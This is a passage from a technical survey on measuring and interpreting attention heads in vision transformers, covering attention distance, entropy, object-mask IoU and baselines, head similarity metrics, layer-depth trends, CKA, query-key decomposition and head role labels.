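In *AttentionViz*, Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2023) found related patterns without averaging attention. Their tool plots a head's query and key vectors as points in one space, arranged so that pairs with high attention tend to lie close together. When they coloured the points by row and column, they found that four heads in the first two layers of a ViT with 32-pixel patches link each patch to its left, right, upper or lower neighbour. In layers 3 and 4, they saw heads that attend to a patch's whole row or column.

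Distance and entropy don't distinguish a row head from a column head. On a 14 × 14 grid, both heads score 4.64 patch widths and 2.64 nats if each spreads its attention evenly along its row or column, but the offset map shows a horizontal bar for the row head and a vertical bar for the column head. Yeh and colleagues used 10 images per head for this model. That is enough to notice a pattern tied to position, because every image contributes 49 queries, but measuring how consistently the pattern holds across photographs would take more images.

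A uniform head has a flat offset map, with a value of 1/196 at every offset, but only if we divide the total attention at each offset by n_Δ, the number of queries that have a patch at that offset. All 196 queries have a patch at offset zero, but only 49 have one seven to the right and seven down. If we divide by 196 at every offset, the uniform head's map peaks in the middle, which makes the head look local.

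A central blob can also come from a head that ignores position. Yeh and colleagues tested the same model on artificial colour gradients and found one head that links patches of similar hue and another that links patches of similar brightness, wherever they are in the image. In photographs, neighbouring patches tend to have similar colours, so the offset map of such a head would probably show a soft blob around the query. Running the head on images where nearby patches are no more similar in colour than distant ones would show whether the blob comes from position or colour.

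### Overlap with an object

Researchers usually report how well a head's thresholded map matches a labelled object as IoU, the Jaccard score from the previous section. If S is the set of patches in the mask and G the set covered by the object, then

IoU = |S ∩ G| / |S ∪ G|

Its range is 0 to 1, though papers often multiply it by 100.

The attention map has no edges of its own, so someone has to choose a threshold. Suppose an object covers 36 of 196 patches, and a head puts 70% of its weight evenly on the object and 30% evenly on the background. Here is how that one map scores under four rules:

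| Patches kept in the mask | Size of the mask | IoU (calculated here) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The top ones that together hold 60% of the attention | 31 | 0.86 |
| The top ones that together hold 90% of the attention | 143 | 0.25 |
| The top 60% of patches | 118 | 0.31 |
| All with more than the average weight | 36 | 1.00 |

All four rules are in use. The first three appeared in the previous section, in the work of Caron, Naseer, Siméoni and their colleagues. Walmer and colleagues also keep 60% of the attention. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (Nozawa, Lin and Ng, 2026) uses the average-weight rule, and adds losses to DINOv2 training that push heads towards different parts of the image.

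The average-weight rule looks best in the table only because the example is so clean. If a single background patch took 80% of the attention and the rest kept their proportions, every object patch would fall below the average and the mask would contain only that background patch. Important results should be shown over a range of thresholds.

Scores from different papers can't be compared without the details of the procedure. Nozawa and colleagues report a mean IoU of 58.10 on PASCAL VOC 2012 for their baseline DINOv2 model, while Caron and colleagues reported 45.9 for DINO on the same dataset. Nozawa and colleagues used a larger model, averaged over heads instead of taking the best head, and used a different threshold. They also merged all labelled objects in an image into one foreground. Any of these could account for much of the gap.

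#### The centre baseline

A random mask can have an IoU well above zero. A head with nearly even attention keeps about 60% of the patches under the first rule. If those patches are scattered at random and the object covers a quarter of the image, the expected overlap is about 0.15 of the image and the union about 0.70, which gives an IoU of 0.21, or 21%. The untrained network in Caron and colleagues' comparison scored 22.0%, about what we would expect from a random mask.

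Random masks are a weak baseline, though, because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. A fixed block in the centre of the image is a better one. Suppose the block is 8 × 8 patches and the object is 6 patches wide and 8 high, shifted two patches to the right of centre. They share 40 patches and together cover 72, so the IoU is 0.56. The block gets this score even though it is the same for every photograph.

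A centre mask's score depends on the photographs, so the mask has to be scored on the same images as the head, and in the same way. A fair mask is built from other labelled images, for example by averaging their object masks. A second control scores the head's map for one photograph against the object in another. This keeps the head's general biases, such as one towards the lower half of the image, but removes any link between the map and the photograph it is scored on. Only the part of the head's score above both controls is evidence that the head follows objects.

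Walmer and colleagues report the IoU of the best head in each layer. They computed chance scores for their clustering and downstream tasks by replacing the features with random noise. For the masks, a centre blob would be a harder baseline than noise because it would tend to overlap the objects more.

### Similarity between heads

Two heads can have the same distance and entropy and attend to entirely different patches. To compare them directly, we can treat their attention rows for the same query as vectors and take the cosine of the angle between them:

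cos(a, b) = Σ_j a_j·b_j / (√(Σ_j a_j²) · √(Σ_j b_j²))

*EIT* (2022), which proposes a modified transformer and is not specific to vision, averages this over all queries, all inputs and all pairs of heads in a layer. To remove each head's comparison with itself, the printed formula subtracts the number of heads, but each head is compared with itself once per query. With twelve identical heads and 196 queries, the formula therefore gives 1.09 instead of 1.

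Attention weights are never negative, so the cosine similarity between unrelated heads averages above 0. If each head attends evenly to its own random half of the patches, the expected cosine is 0.5. Two uniform heads have a cosine of exactly 1 even though neither favors any patch, which is a reason to interpret similarity together with entropy.

Another option is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Masked Image Modeling* (2022) uses to compare the heads within each layer of models from three training methods:

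KL(a ‖ b) = Σ_j a_j · ln(a_j / b_j)

KL divergence is 0 for identical rows and has no upper limit. It also depends on the order of the two distributions. If a is spread evenly over one row of the grid and b over the whole grid, KL(a ‖ b) is 2.64 nats, but KL(b ‖ a) is infinite because a is zero on patches where b is not. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so real values stay finite, but tiny weights can dominate them. An analyst should state the direction or average the two.

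Both measures ignore how far apart patches are. If one head attends one patch to the left and another attends two patches to the left, their cosine is 0, the same as for two heads that attend to opposite corners. Comparing the offset maps by eye shows that the first two heads are similar, and blurring the maps slightly before taking the cosine raises their score.

A related question is whether the queries within one head attend to different tokens. *Hybrid Distillation* (2023) measures this with normalised mutual information:

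NMI = I(q, k) / √(H(q) · H(k))

With every query equally likely, I(q, k) is the entropy of the average attention row minus the average entropy of the individual rows. If all queries attend to the same patches in the same proportions, those two entropies are equal and the NMI is 0. The NMI is 1 if each patch attends only to itself, and 0.5 if each attends evenly to the patches in its own row of a square grid. We can therefore use the NMI to judge whether one query's map represents the whole head. Almost any query's map does when the NMI is near 0, but when it is near 1, we can learn little from one patch's map about what the others attend to.

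The ratio can't distinguish a uniform head from one in which all queries share the same focused map, because both score 0. If every query puts all its weight on the same token, H(k) is also 0 and the ratio is undefined.

### What averaging does to the numbers

The distance of an averaged attention matrix equals the average of the individual matrices' distances, so the order of the steps doesn't matter. But the average may match none of the values behind it. A head's distance of 5 may come from queries that all attend five patches away, or from half that attend to themselves and half that attend ten patches away. A layer's average can combine two kinds of head in the same way. Plotting the individual values is easy and distinguishes these cases.

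For entropy, the order does matter, because the entropy of an averaged map is always at least the average entropy of the original maps. In a layer with 16 heads, each attending evenly to its own block of 12 patches, every head has an entropy of 2.48 nats. Their mean map covers 192 patches evenly and has an entropy of 5.26 nats, almost the maximum, so the layer appears to attend to everything indiscriminately.

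Something similar happens in the models of Nozawa and colleagues. In their baseline DINOv2 model, the maps of the 16 last-layer heads, averaged over ImageNet, mostly concentrate around the centre. With one of the added losses, which ties a head's focus to a cropped region, different heads favour different places, and the mean over heads covers a broader area. Someone who saw only the two mean maps might think the heads had become less focused.

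The wider variety in where heads attend didn't by itself improve the object masks made from their average. On PASCAL VOC, the model with this loss alone scored 57.82, against 58.10 for the baseline, and only the combination with a second loss raised the score, to 60.68.

Averaging attention maps over photographs can make a head whose attention depends on the photograph look like one whose attention is fixed. Suppose a head puts all its attention on one patch of the main subject, and the position of that patch is spread evenly over the central 7 × 7 patches across a collection. The head's entropy is 0 in every photograph, but its averaged map is a uniform central square with an entropy of 3.89. A head that always attends evenly to those 49 patches has the same averaged map. Computing entropy for each photograph before averaging distinguishes the two heads, as does the control that swaps photographs.

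### Patch size and resolution

The same region of an image contains more patches when the patches are smaller, which moves most of these measures even if the head attends to the same things. These are the uniform baselines for a 224-pixel image:

| Patch size | Grid | Distance in patch widths | Distance in pixels | Maximum entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 pixels | 7 × 7 | 3.61 | 116 | 3.89 |
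| 16 pixels | 14 × 14 | 7.28 | 116 | 5.28 |
| 8 pixels | 28 × 28 | 14.59 | 117 | 6.66 |

Pixels or image widths are better units for comparing models with different patch sizes, and Walmer and colleagues scale their grids for this reason. Heads that attend at a fixed offset are an exception, because the same offset on the patch grid can be a different distance in pixels. For example, "one patch to the left" is 32 pixels in a model with 32-pixel patches and 8 in a model with 8-pixel patches.

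Dividing entropy by its maximum doesn't fully correct for patch size either. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 14 patches, each 16 pixels wide, scores 0.50. The same area contains 56 patches that are 8 pixels wide, and a head that attends evenly to them scores 0.60.

Large patches limit how well object masks can score. If a pole 8 pixels wide runs down a column of 16-pixel patches, even a mask of exactly the right patches covers twice the pole's area, so its IoU with the pixel-level label can't exceed 0.5.

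Enlarging the input image to 448 pixels, with 16-pixel patches, expands the grid to 28 × 28 and doubles the uniform distance to 233 pixels, but barely changes that distance in image widths. The larger image may also change where a head attends. The model learned position embeddings for a 14 × 14 grid, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues interpolate between them to fill the larger one, so the head receives position information in a form that was absent from pretraining. Measuring at the training resolution first gives a reference point for distinguishing a real change in attention from the effect of image size on the measurement.

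## What changes between early and late layers

A common description of ViTs is that early layers mix local and global attention, while late layers attend across the whole image. This description is based on measurements of attention distance, and it fits some training methods better than others. The similarity between layers, the kinds of token that attend to each other and the usefulness of the features also vary with depth, but they often change at different points in the network than attention distance does.

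### The standard account

Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured the attention distance of every head in a ViT with 16 heads per layer, using 128 images. Some heads in the lowest layers attended to most of the image, while others attended only to the query patch and its surroundings. Attention distance grew with depth, and most heads in the second half of the network attended widely.

"An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words" tested hybrid models, in which a convolutional network processes the image before the ViT does. Highly local attention was less pronounced in these models, which suggests that early local heads in a plain ViT do some of what convolutions would otherwise do.

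In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) averaged attention distances over 5,000 ImageNet photographs and plotted them for the two lowest and two highest layers. They trained most of their ViTs on JFT-300M, an in-house Google collection of about 300 million images. The lowest layers again contained both local and global heads, but every head in the highest layers was global. The plots leave out 20 of the 24 layers in a ViT-L, so they can't show whether attention distance rises steadily in between.

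Whether the lowest layers learned to attend locally depended on the training data. When Raghu and colleagues trained ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14 on ImageNet alone, with 1.3 million images, those layers didn't learn local attention, and both models were much less accurate than with a larger dataset. The smaller ViT-B/32 learned local heads from ImageNet alone and, they report, performs about as well without the larger dataset. They therefore suggest a link between local heads and accuracy.

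The link between local heads and accuracy is weaker than it seems. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that pretraining on JFT-300M instead of ImageNet raised ViT-L/16's ImageNet accuracy from 76.5% to 87.1%, but it also raised ViT-B/32's from 73.4% to 80.7%. Both models improved substantially, though only ViT-L/16 needed the extra data to learn local heads. With three models, it's also hard to separate the effect of local heads from the other benefits of more data.

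There is better evidence for what the local heads compute. Raghu and colleagues compared the outputs of groups of first-layer heads, ordered from most local to most global, with those of the early layers of a ResNet, a standard convolutional network. The more global the heads, the less their outputs resembled the ResNet's.

An early global head also has less information available than a late one. In the first layer, each patch token contains only the pixels of its own patch and its position. A first-layer head can therefore pool patches of a similar colour from across the image, but it can't pick out the patches that belong to a dog unless the pixels of a single patch are enough to identify them. A head in layer 10 with the same attention distance attends to tokens that have already exchanged information in nine earlier layers.

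### Six training methods compared

Walmer and colleagues measured average attention distance in every layer of ViT-B/16 models trained with six methods. In all six, they found many global heads in the first layers and shorter average distances around layers 3 to 6, counting from 1. After that, average distance rose again in the supervised, CLIP, DINO and MoCo models, whose last layers had only global heads. It stayed lower in MAE and BEiT, whose late layers still had heads ranging widely from local to global.

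The claim about the highest layers held for four of the six methods, but average distance did not grow steadily in any of the models. Walmer and colleagues say the early dip contrasts with Raghu and colleagues' findings, although plots of only a model's lowest and highest layers would have missed it. The training data also differed, since Walmer and colleagues' supervised model was trained on ImageNet-21k and ImageNet.

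The pattern depended little on model size. Walmer and colleagues repeated the measurement on 20 models, from ViT-S to ViT-H, with patches 8 to 32 pixels wide. When they plotted distance against relative depth, models trained with the same method had similar profiles. A model's training method is therefore a better guide to its late layers than its size is.

The difference makes sense given what the models have to produce. Reconstruction requires the late layers of MAE and BEiT to keep details about every region, while the other four methods train the network to summarise the image as a whole. However, this explanation was formed after the results were known, and the training methods differ in more than their objectives.

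#### Heads that attend to one side

Walmer and colleagues found fixed-offset heads in all 20 models. In the supervised, CLIP, DINO and MoCo models, these heads typically appeared only in the first three to six layers, while in MAE and BEiT they also appeared deeper. An analyst who inspects only the last layer of a DINO model will probably miss them.

These heads may explain how a ViT detects spatial arrangements. A convolutional filter has separate weights for each neighbouring position, so it can respond to an eye to the left of a nose but not to one on the right. A head that always attends one patch to the left can also make this distinction, whereas a head that attends equally in all directions can only indicate that an eye is nearby.

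Every model has such heads, which shows that ViTs reliably learn them. Walmer and colleagues conclude that ViTs need them, but showing this would require removing the heads or preventing them from forming. Without them, a network might still recover direction from the position information in the tokens.

### How similar the layers are

A second way to study depth is to compare the token vectors themselves. Researchers often use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two layers agree about which inputs are similar to each other. For m inputs, let X hold one layer's vectors and Y the other's, one row per input. CKA first computes all pairwise dot products within each layer:

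K = X·Xᵀ, L = Y·Yᵀ

It then centres both matrices, giving K′ and L′, and takes the cosine between them as if each were one long vector:

CKA = Σ_ij K′_ij·L′_ij / (√(Σ_ij K′_ij²) · √(Σ_ij L′_ij²))

The result is 1 if the layers arrange the inputs in the same way, even when one layer is a rotated copy of the other and no individual neuron matches.

Raghu and colleagues used centered kernel alignment (CKA) to compare all pairs of layers. They found that early and late layers were highly similar in ViTs but formed distinct stages in ResNets. CKA can be high even when a layer has added something important, so this similarity doesn't necessarily mean that late ViT layers do little.

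Suppose an early layer has one number per image, 1 for two animals and −1 for two vehicles. A later layer adds a second number that separates day from night within each pair. If both numbers have the same scale, the CKA between the layers is 0.71. If the later layer also triples the first number, CKA rises to 0.99. The later layer adds the same distinction in both cases, but in the second case the old distinction dominates the dot products.

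Residual connections make this overlap between layers likely because each layer adds its output to the representation it receives. Raghu and colleagues tested their role by training ViTs without the residual connections in one layer. The representations before and after that layer had very little in common, and accuracy fell by 4% when the layer was in the middle of the network.

#### Patch tokens change early, the CLS token late

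The same study measured how much each attention or MLP step changes a token by dividing the length of the token's existing vector by the length of the vector the step adds. A ratio of 10 means the added vector is one tenth as long as the existing one. In a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, the ratio for the CLS token was high in the first half of the network and low in the second. Patch tokens showed the opposite pattern.

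In this model, an early CLS attention map describes a step that changes the CLS token relatively little, so it is more natural to study patch queries in early layers and the CLS query in late ones. The ratio doesn't measure how much a step matters, because a later layer can still use information carried by a short vector.

Walmer and colleagues found a related shift with a different measure, using CKA to compare the residual stream with the output of each attention step. In the supervised and CLIP models, the two were similar in the early layers but became very different starting in the middle layers. DINO and MoCo showed no such shift, so the change in the middle of the network may be specific to some training methods.

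In models such as BEiT and the larger MAEs, the last layer isn't the most abstract one. Their late layers resembled their early layers more than their middle ones. Walmer and colleagues suggest that these late layers rebuild the local detail needed for reconstruction.

#### How much of the similarity is position

Two layers can also look alike because both still carry the position of each patch. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) separates position from content by splitting each token vector into three parts:

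token = overall mean + position part + content part

The overall mean is the average over all images and positions. The position part is the average over images at one position, minus the overall mean. The content part is what remains, so it varies with the image.

Suppose a layer has one number per token, and we look at two positions in two photographs. The number at the first position is 5 in the first photograph and 7 in the second, and the number at the second position is 1 and then 3. The overall mean is 4, the position parts are 2 and −2, and the content parts at both positions are −1 in the first photograph and 1 in the second. If a later layer keeps the position parts but reverses the content parts, the numbers become 7 and 5 at the first position and 3 and 1 at the second. The correlation between the full values of the two layers is then 0.6, but the correlation between their content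 parts is −1.

The paper applies the split to 5,000 ImageNet images in a supervised ViT-B/16 and in DINOv2-B/14 with register tokens. Removing the position part made the early and late layers of DINOv2 much less similar, but changed little in the supervised model. The supervised result supports what Raghu and colleagues found for supervised ViTs, but a raw similarity plot for DINOv2 understates how much the content changes between early and late layers.

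### From similar tokens to dissimilar ones

Attention distance measures how far the attended patches are from the query, but not whether they resemble it. *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers* (Pan, Philip and colleagues, 2024) studied this resemblance across 16 models from six families, including supervised ViTs, CLIP, DINO and SimMIM, which learns by filling in masked pixels.

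One study first used 2,001 photographs that each contain a group of similar objects and one that stands out. For each photograph, it took one patch on the odd object and one on the group, and measured how much of each patch's attention fell on objects of the same kind, on the other kind and on the background. In most models, attention to the same kind of object dominated in the early layers, while the share on other objects and the background grew with depth.

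The result is hard to interpret because early layers also contain more local heads. If the odd object covers 4 of 196 patches and the query is one of them, a head that attends only to the query patch puts 100% of its attention on the object, while a head that attends evenly to the whole image puts 2% there. Neither head responds to objects. A fair test of grouping would compare patches on the object with other patches at the same distance from the query.

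#### The query-key decomposition, step by step

Pan and colleagues then looked at the weights, which don't depend on any particular image. Before scaling and softmax, the attention score between query token i and key token j is

s_ij = x_i·W_Q·W_Kᵀ·x_jᵀ

The two weight matrices matter here only through their product, M = W_Q·W_Kᵀ. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits M into a sum of simple parts, called modes:

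M = Σ_n σ_n·u_n·v_nᵀ

Each mode has a query direction u_n, a key direction v_n and a strength σ_n. A Base model has up to 64 modes per head. The score becomes

s_ij = Σ_n σ_n·(x_i·u_n)·(x_j·v_n)

A mode raises the attention score when the query token points along u_n and the key token points along v_n. If u_n and v_n point in the same direction, tokens with that feature attend to other tokens with the same feature. If they are at right angles, tokens with one feature attend to tokens with a different feature.

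For example, suppose each token holds three numbers that measure how much it resembles a wheel, a door and a road. A head has one mode of strength 3 that links wheels to wheels, and another of strength 1 that links doors to roads. A wheel token then gets a score of 3 with another wheel token, and a door token gets a score of 1 with a road token. A road token gets a score of 0 with a door token, because the link only goes from doors to roads.

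Pan and colleagues summarise a head by the cosine between each mode's two directions, weighted by strength:

average cosine = Σ_n σ_n·cos(u_n, v_n) / Σ_n σ_n

The example head scores (3 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 4 = 0.75, so it mostly links tokens to similar ones.

Across the 16 models, the average cosine was high in early layers and tended to fall with depth, reaching 0 in the middle layers of some models. Pan and colleagues interpret this as a shift from grouping similar patches to adding context from dissimilar ones. Some individual modes fit this interpretation, such as those linking parts of an object or linking an object to its background.

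#### What the cosine leaves open

In a space of 768 dimensions, two random directions have a cosine close to 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.04 (calculated here), so an untrained head with no preference would also average near 0. High values in early layers are clear evidence that tokens attend to similar tokens. A value near 0 in a late layer shows only that this preference has gone. Clearly negative values, or modes with a recognisable meaning, would be evidence that the head attends more to dissimilar tokens.

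Weighting modes by strength can also overstate their importance. A strong mode has little effect on attention if hardly any patch in real photographs points along its directions. Pan and colleagues also leave out the bias terms of the query and key because these do not depend on the tokens. But in models with such biases, the query bias multiplied by a token's key raises or lowers that token's score for every query, so the decomposition misses attention that a token receives regardless of the query.

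The trend reversed in the last few layers of DINO, DeiT, the pretrained SimMIM and the huge ViT models, where the average cosine rose again. Pan and colleagues suggest that the last layers follow the training objective most closely, and that reconstructing masked patches requires tokens to be consistent with each other. The rise disappeared after they fine-tuned SimMIM for classification, which supports this explanation. The rise in the huge supervised ViTs is harder to explain this way.

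*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* repeats the analysis on newer weights. In both the supervised ViT and DINOv2 with registers, each mode's two directions were well aligned in early layers and nearly at right angles in late ones. The supervised model also had negative alignment values, while DINOv2's stayed closer to 0. The trend therefore holds in one current self-supervised model, though the supervised model's negative values better fit the interpretation that late layers add context.

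Two tokens can be similar just because their positions are similar, so separating position from content, as the paper does, helps here too. In both models, most of the query-key interaction involved content, especially in deeper layers. Interactions that combine content with position had more weight in DINOv2 than in the supervised model.

### Which layers have useful features

#### Object maps level off early

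Walmer and colleagues scored how well attention maps matched labelled objects in every layer, using the score of the best head in each. The scores levelled off around layers 3 to 6 in all six ViT-B/16 models. They conclude that the models separate objects from their background well by the middle layers. This conclusion is strong for the evidence, because the scores reflect only the best head in each layer and the study did not compare them with the score of a centre mask.

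Comparing earlier and later layers of the same model avoids this problem, because the photographs are also the same. In the supervised and CLIP models, the scores dropped around the middle of the network, and the maps began to show a few bright spots that repeated across heads and layers and had no clear relation to the scene. In the larger set of 20 models, a CLIP model with 32-pixel patches was an exception and kept better maps in its late layers.

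The features generally improved with depth, even where the attention maps got worse. Walmer and colleagues grouped 5,000 images by their CLS tokens and checked how well the groups matched the image labels. The match improved with depth in every model except BEiT, where it fell in the last layers. The supervised and CLIP models also gained much of their classification accuracy in the last few layers, after their attention maps had deteriorated.

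A poor attention map is therefore not a reason to reject a layer's features. By the late layers, a few tokens may carry information from the whole image, and the MLP steps can improve the features without moving information between patches.

#### The best layer depends on the task

The table gives the layer with the best result for each ViT-B/16 model in the comparison by Walmer and colleagues, with layers numbered from 1 to 12. The first two tasks use the CLS token, and the last two use patch tokens.

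| Training method | Image classification | Image retrieval | Video object segmentation | Keypoint matching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised | 12 | 12 | 8 | 9 |
| CLIP | 12 | 12 | 9 | 8 |
| DINO | 12 | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| MoCo | 12 | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| MAE | 12 | 10 | 12 | 11 |
| BEiT | 8 | 8 | 9 | 8 |

The last layer was best for classification in every model except BEiT, but it was never best for keypoint matching. Keypoint matching requires finding the same point, such as the tip of an ear, on two different animals. Studies of how a model represents parts of objects should therefore include layers 8 to 11.

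These positions also depend on how the researcher extracts the features. For video segmentation, Walmer and colleagues enlarged each frame and processed it in tiles to get a finer grid, which moved the best layer of the supervised ViT-L/16 from 19 to 13, out of 24. The best layer also depends on the precision required. For keypoint matching in the supervised ViT-B/16, it moved from 9 to 8 to 7 as the allowed error shrank from 10% to 5% to 1% of the image size. The 1% result is weak evidence, since fewer than 1% of the matches were correct at that precision.

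*Perception Encoder* (2025) reports a similar result for a newer family of models that learn from images and videos with text. The models' best general-purpose features were in intermediate layers and worked for tasks including classification, object detection and depth estimation. In the older CLIP models, the last layer was best for classification and retrieval, so the middle layers may be better for a wider range of tasks in the newer family.

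Labelling individual neurons with the concepts they respond to shows that, in several ViTs, early layers mostly encode colours and textures, while later layers encode more specific things such as objects and animals. The number of different concepts also grows with depth, although fine-tuning for a particular task generally reduces it. These labels describe what information is present in a layer but don't identify the heads that brought it there.

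### Layers that repeat the same computation

*Block-Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers* (2025) finds that the layers of many ViTs fall into a few contiguous phases. Layers within a phase are similar to each other and less similar to those in the next phase. The pattern appeared in models with different sizes, tasks and training objectives.

Similar tokens don't prove that the layers perform the same operation, as the CKA example showed. The paper therefore tests the idea by building Raptor, a substitute for the trained network. An algorithm finds the boundaries between phases, and then one block per phase replaces all of that phase's layers by running several times with the same weights. Raptor has to match the original network's intermediate layers as well as its output, which prevents one block from doing all the computation.

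According to *One Block, Multiple Depths* (2026), Raptor recovers most of the original performance with four distinct blocks. That four blocks can approximate the original layers is much better evidence for repeated computation than a similarity plot, but it doesn't show that the original heads in a phase are interchangeable.

*Loop to Look Better* (2026) finds phases of this kind in the image encoders of vision-language models. It uses them to decide which layers to run repeatedly when a question requires a closer look at the image, and it searches the middle-to-late layers by default. But the phases may depend partly on position. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* found that the blocks visible in DINOv2's similarity plot disappeared when it analyzed content alone.

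Phases are still useful for choosing which layers to inspect. If layers 5 to 8 form one phase, inspecting all four may reveal less than inspecting one of them and one layer from each of the other phases. Phase boundaries differ between models, so they have to be identified in the model under study.

*Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition* (2026) trains a ViT with only one block, applied repeatedly, so every step uses the same heads and weights. If a head's attention becomes more global in later steps, the cause must be the tokens it receives. Trends with depth in an ordinary ViT can have the same cause, so global attention in layer 9 doesn't show that the layer's weights are specialized for it. One way to check is to give the layer tokens from a different depth and see how its attention changes.

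### Reading a depth profile

A plot of attention distance by layer shows how far the heads in each layer attend, on average, for one model and one set of images. The plot isn't enough to infer how much information about the scene the model has captured.

A token can still mainly resemble its own input patch after many rounds of global attention. Raghu and colleagues compared final-layer tokens with the input patches at every position and found that tokens from the interior of the image were most similar to their own patch, even though the heads in the highest layers were global. This was because of the residual stream. When they measured which input pixels affected a late attention step's output, the token's own patch dominated only when they included the residual stream. Tokens were less localised in a ViT that averages its patch tokens for classification instead of using a CLS token.

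Short attention distances don't keep information local either. If every head attends only to the 3 × 3 block of patches around the query, a token can hold information from 9 patches after one layer and from a 13 × 13 block after six. For a patch near the centre of a 14 × 14 grid, that is 169 of the 196 patches. Information can spread even faster through the CLS token, which can collect it from a distant patch in one layer and pass it to any other patch in the next, but attention distance doesn't measure this route.

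A trend in the layer averages may not describe any individual head. Suppose the first layer has four heads with an attention distance of 0.05 image widths and eight at 0.5, while the fifth layer has eight at 0.05 and four at 0.5. The average falls from 0.35 to 0.20, but it would be misleading to say that "heads become more local", because both layers contain the same two kinds of head in different proportions. In a standard ViT, head 3 of layer 1 and head 3 of layer 5 have separate weights and share only their number. We can follow a head through depth only in a model that reuses the same block.

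The distance profiles need to be measured again on DINOv2 and DINOv3, because Dosovitskiy, Raghu, Walmer and their colleagues measured earlier models. There is no reason to assume that either newer model shares DINO's early dip. The measurement requires a few thousand images and no labels.

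## What differences between heads show

The heads in a layer all receive the same tokens, but each has its own weights, so two heads with the same attention distance can have very different functions. Researchers often describe a head's function with a role label, such as "colour head" or "background head". "Colour head" can mean that patches of one colour attend to each other, that the head's output varies with the colours in the image, or that the model gets colours wrong without the head. The method the analyst used to assign the label determines which of these claims is justified.

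### Labels from attention patterns

In *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined all 144 heads of a 12-layer ViT with 16-pixel patches on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They kept roughly the strongest 1% of each head's patch-to-patch weights and trained an autoencoder (a network that compresses and then reconstructs its input) on the resulting patterns. They then plotted the compressed versions so that similar patterns lay close together.

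Some early heads each formed a tight cluster of attention patterns from many photographs. These heads attend in the same way whatever the image contains. Patterns from late heads changed with the photograph, so they scattered across one large cluster. A single attention map can therefore represent one of these early heads fairly well, but not a late head.

Li and colleagues also sorted the patterns into 13 types and describe the list as exhaustive. With 196 patches, the strongest 1% of weights is 384, or about two per query patch. The list therefore covers each head's strongest links but not how it spreads the rest of its attention.

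#### From a pattern to a role

Head 4 of layer 0 (both numbered from 0) has one of the best-supported labels in the study, because the attention map, its consistency across images and the interventions all support it. The head's patches attend almost entirely to themselves, and its entropy was low across the 1,000 photographs. On a photograph of a macaw, removing the head pushed "macaw" out of the model's top five predictions. Removing only its patch-to-patch attention also lowered the probability of "macaw", whereas removing only the attention that involved the CLS token had little effect.

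In two other heads near head 4 in the plot, patches also attended mainly to themselves, but more weakly and less consistently. "Self-attending head" would describe all three, although only head 4 was important to the prediction.

Head 9 of layer 0 was also important, because of the CLS token's attention to itself. On entering that layer, the CLS token is the same vector for every image, so if it attends only to itself, the head always adds the same vector to it. The model may depend on that added vector, but the vector contains no information about the image.

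Late heads are harder to label. In a photograph of a macaw, the CLS token in head 5 of layer 11 attended to four groups of patches that matched the blue of the bird's wings. Removing the attention between the CLS token and the patches lowered the probability of "macaw". This is good evidence that the head helped recognise this macaw, but one photograph can't show whether it responds to wings, to blue or to whatever best identifies the object.

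Judging a head from one photograph can be misleading, as with head 9 of layer 11. In a photograph of an overskirt, the CLS token in this head attended to a fence in the background, and removing the head raised the probability of the correct label. The model's top two guesses for this photograph were types of fence. In another photograph, the CLS token attended to a face with sunglasses, and removing the head lowered the probability of "sunglasses". An analyst who saw only one of these photographs might call this a background head or a face head, depending on the photograph. The head may attend to whatever supports one of the model's candidate labels, but two photographs are too few to establish that.

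#### Labels from artificial images

Researchers can control what varies in artificial images. Besides the hue and brightness heads, Yeh and colleagues found a head that links patches with similar stripes. They gave a ViT with 32-pixel patches images of stripes with different spacings and angles, then plotted the head's query and key vectors. The patches were ordered by spacing along one axis and by angle along the other. In images of concentric circles, patches with similar curves attended to each other.

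These plots cover several images at once, so the findings don't depend on one striking map. On COCO photographs, the distance between a query and a key had a mean rank correlation of −0.873 with their dot product across this model's heads, so closeness in such a plot is a good but imperfect sign of high attention. The colour gradients also ran in all directions, so position doesn't explain the hue result.

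The stimuli limit what the labels can mean, though, because a head that links patches that look alike in any respect would sort colour gradients by hue, grey gradients by brightness and stripes by angle. A "hue head" should sort patches by hue but not by brightness or angle. Yeh and colleagues found different heads for hue and brightness, which is some evidence against a general similarity head. One of the experts they interviewed also proposed showing the same striped patch on a zebra and on an umbrella to check whether the patch's attention changes.

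Even if a head passed all these tests, its label would describe only where it attends. Yeh and colleagues state that their account covers the attention weights between tokens, not the information that passes between them.

#### Text and edge detectors

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Fine-Tuned Vision Transformers on Distorted Images* (Bahador, 2025) studied a ViT fine-tuned on spectrograms, which plot a signal's frequencies over time. The model had to predict the start time, start frequency and end frequency of a chirp, a signal whose frequency changes. The images also contained titles, axis labels and colour bars, which were irrelevant to the task.

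Bahador inspected attention maps and identified heads in layers 4 and 6 to 11, counting from 1, that attended only to the chirp. Bahador also labeled some early heads as text detectors and others as edge or corner detectors.

The main evidence beyond the maps comes from removing heads one at a time. Removing a head raised the prediction error by an average of 0.11% in the first three layers and 0.34% in layer 6. Both effects are very small. They suggest that the layer 6 heads matter more, but they don't confirm the labels. The increases in layer 6 had a standard deviation of only 0.02 percentage points, so the heads that attend only to the chirp can hardly have mattered more than the others in that layer.

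The way Bahador drew the maps also makes the labels less certain. Each map runs from its own lowest weight to its own highest:

scaled weight = (weight − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

A map with weights between 0.0050 and 0.0052 can therefore look as sharp as one with weights between 0 and 0.5. The maps also leave out the CLS token, although the model makes its prediction from that token alone. Head 12 of layer 12 is one of the study's examples of a head that attends to several irrelevant features. Layer 12 is the last layer, so attention between its patches can't affect the prediction.

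The text-detector label needs a control as well. Titles and axis labels usually sit around the edge of a plot, so a head that always attends to the edge would look like a text detector. Moving the text into the middle of the image would distinguish the two.

### Labels from what a head writes

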